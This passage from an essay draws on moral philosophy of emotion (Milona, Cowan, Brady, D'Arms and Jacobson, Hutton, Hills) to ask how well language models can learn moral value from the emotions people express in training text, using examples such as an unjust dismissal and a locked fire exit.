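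Some shared errors come from the feelings themselves. *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously*, a 2016 paper by Michael Milona, discusses the philosopher András Szigeti's example of guilt, which people tend not to feel when they contribute to a collective harm such as pollution. Szigeti explains this by proposing that guilt evolved to deal with a single act that visibly harms one or a few people. If he is right, honest reports would still make pollution look like a minor wrong, however many were collected.

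Milona replies that emotions needn't represent every value directly, just as people can learn about protons through perception without seeing any. People can learn from emotion that losing one's health is bad, and combine this with the principle that morality requires unselfish concern for others' welfare. They can then conclude that pollution is wrong even if they don't feel guilty about it. Training text contains such arguments as well as emotional reactions, so a model could learn to correct some shared errors in the same way, if the arguments are good.

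### What do emotions reveal?

How much the gap matters also depends on what emotions contribute to knowledge of value. Milona defends sentimental perceptualism, a strong form of the perceptual theory. On this view, all substantive knowledge of value ultimately depends on emotion. If this view is right, the gap weakens the inheritance claim most, because there is nothing like an observation of value behind an expressed emotion that nobody felt.

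But perceptualists don't have to trust every emotion. In one of Milona's examples, a man walking on a bike path gets angry when a cyclist shouts at him to move to the walking path. He then dismisses his anger as mistaken because he believes it is good to look out for other people's safety, a belief that rests on earlier emotions. Milona also expects emotions to become more reliable as people learn more facts. A model should therefore learn more from people's considered accounts of why they dismissed their anger than from their first angry replies, which may well be more common.

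Milona also argues that emotional responses to imagined cases can provide knowledge. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Watching this happen wouldn't obviously help anyone judge it better than reading about it would. If so, novels and thought experiments in the training data can be good evidence about value even though the events in them never happened.

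Cowan, in *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness*, distinguishes two accounts of how an emotion could justify a belief. The reliabilist account bases the justification on the emotion coming from a process that gets things right often enough, while the phenomenalist account bases it on how things seem to the person feeling the emotion. Cowan doesn't discuss AI, but if the reliabilist account is right, a model that feels nothing could still have a reliable process for identifying wrongs, and each distortion matters only as far as it makes that process less accurate. If the phenomenalist account is right, such a model has no justification of this kind and must rely entirely on other people's.

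Cowan also considers how an emotion can go wrong even when the person really feels it. In his example, a gold prospector called Wishful Willy wants gold so badly that a yellowish pebble looks like a nugget to him. Most people would say that Willy isn't justified in believing it is gold. Outrage reinforced by likes may be similar, since the person sincerely experiences an act as terrible partly because seeing it that way has been rewarded. And if an emotion rests on an unjustified belief, the emotion may be unjustified too. Someone who carelessly believes an invented story can be truly furious about it, but their fury isn't evidence that anyone did wrong. In both cases the person expresses what they really feel, and the model still learns something false.

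Other philosophers think that emotions respond to value that a person has already registered. *Value Feelings* (2023) says that people register value through a "value feeling", such as the sense that a remark was off, and that anger may or may not follow. Critics object that philosophers invented value feelings to rescue a theory and that there is little evidence for them. *Value Feelings* answers that people often report them in ordinary speech, as when they say that something feels wrong without naming any emotion.

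If emotions are responses to value that people have already sensed, the gap between felt and expressed emotion is less serious. A tired content moderator who no longer gets upset may still sense that a post is cruel, and a flat sentence saying so could record value better than a furious one. Outrage written for likes would not be a response to anything the writer had sensed. But the data would then need to record what people sense, and nobody has compared what people sense with what they write.

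The philosopher Michael Brady (not the William Brady of the outrage studies) argues that emotions hold a person's attention on something and so prompt a search for reasons. If someone says there is a dog outside, nobody asks them to justify what they see, but if they say they are afraid of the dog, it makes sense to ask why. A good answer mentions the dog's teeth or behaviour, not the fear. Brady concludes that emotions lead people to ask questions about value, but that the answers have to come from something else.

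If he is right, performed outrage is less of a problem, because the reasons in the text are what matter. "He sacked Marek for his own mistake" is a reason to think the dismissal unjust, whether or not the writer was angry. But writers often leave such details out, as Ines did.

Milona doubts that emotions prompt reflection by their nature, because anger leads just as naturally to retaliation and animals have emotions without reflecting on them. An emotion leads to reflection only if the person is careful. Fast replies on social media probably record more retaliation and less reflection than long essays do.

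### When an emotion fits but people should hide it

Even a felt emotion that nobody edits can mislead a model that confuses two ways of assessing it. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call an emotion fitting when its object has the features the emotion presents it as having. Whether it is morally right or wise to have the emotion is a separate question. Their example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is envy of a colleague who gets a promotion you wanted. The envy can be fitting, because the colleague has something desirable that you lack, even if it would be petty or harmful to feel it.

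Whether to show an emotion is a separate question from whether it fits. Ines's anger at the manager fits if the dismissal was unjust, even if showing it could cost her her job. Loyalty may be a good reason for Marek's friends to act furious, but it doesn't make the dismissal any worse. In an extreme example from the encyclopedia, a demon threatens to hurt you unless you admire it. The threat gives you a strong reason to admire the demon, but admiration doesn't fit because the demon isn't admirable.

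Training data mix these reasons together. People may have said nothing about the fire exit because it was harmless or because complaining was dangerous. A rater who prefers a calm reply about Marek is judging what a chatbot should show, but a model may learn from this that the dismissal deserves little anger. Asking people separately whether an act deserves anger and whether someone should express it would address this, since even a perfectly accurate record of what people show would not be enough to answer both questions.

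Saim and Jiang found that models can also treat an emotion as informative when it has no bearing on the act. Unrelated emotions seem to affect people's judgements less. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Joshua May concludes that disgust at a foul smell, for example, has only minor effects on moral judgement. The comparison is loose, though, because the models read about someone else's emotion while the people felt their own.

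### Knowing what is valuable without perceiving it

If researchers removed every distortion and a model learned exactly what all 100 workers felt about the locked exit, the average would rise from 3.6 back to 6, and the model could rank the exit above the dismissal. The model would have more information about which acts are bad, but only secondhand, like a colour-blind person who learns from others which objects are red.

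Hutton's *Moral Experience* describes a case that shows what models might still lack. Fred is a utilitarian, so he judges acts roughly by their overall consequences for well-being. After careful thought, he accepts that his theory would allow slavery in rare circumstances. Then he watches *Roots*, a television drama about slavery, and gives up the theory because slavery is obviously wrong. Hutton argues that Fred's emotions gave him something that his earlier reasoning hadn't. A model can learn from Fred's account that he changed his mind and what he concluded, but if it feels nothing, it can't have the experience that convinced him.

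Philosophers disagree about whether moral understanding requires feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison Hills thinks moral understanding is the ability to grasp and explain why an act is wrong and what would have to change for it to be right. A model without feelings could in principle have this ability. It could explain that the dismissal was unjust because the error was the manager's, and that the case would be different if Marek had made it. On Laura Frances Callahan's view, understanding that a practice is wrong because it is racist also involves being disposed to feel angry or sad about it for that reason, and being willing to avoid or oppose it. A model that feels nothing would not meet this standard, however good its explanations were.

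Current models seem to have at least some of the knowledge. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites research that identified broad moral categories from models' internal activity, and suggests that models can form moral abstractions without explicit moral training. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which the values that models expressed depended heavily on how researchers worded the prompt. If a model condemns the dismissal under one wording and excuses it under another, it hardly has the control that Hills describes. Better data on felt emotion might make its answers more accurate, but not necessarily stable.

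If a future model had feelings, it might perceive value for itself rather than only through human accounts, though human text would still have shaped what it felt. A model trained on posts that played down the locked exit might actually feel very little about it.
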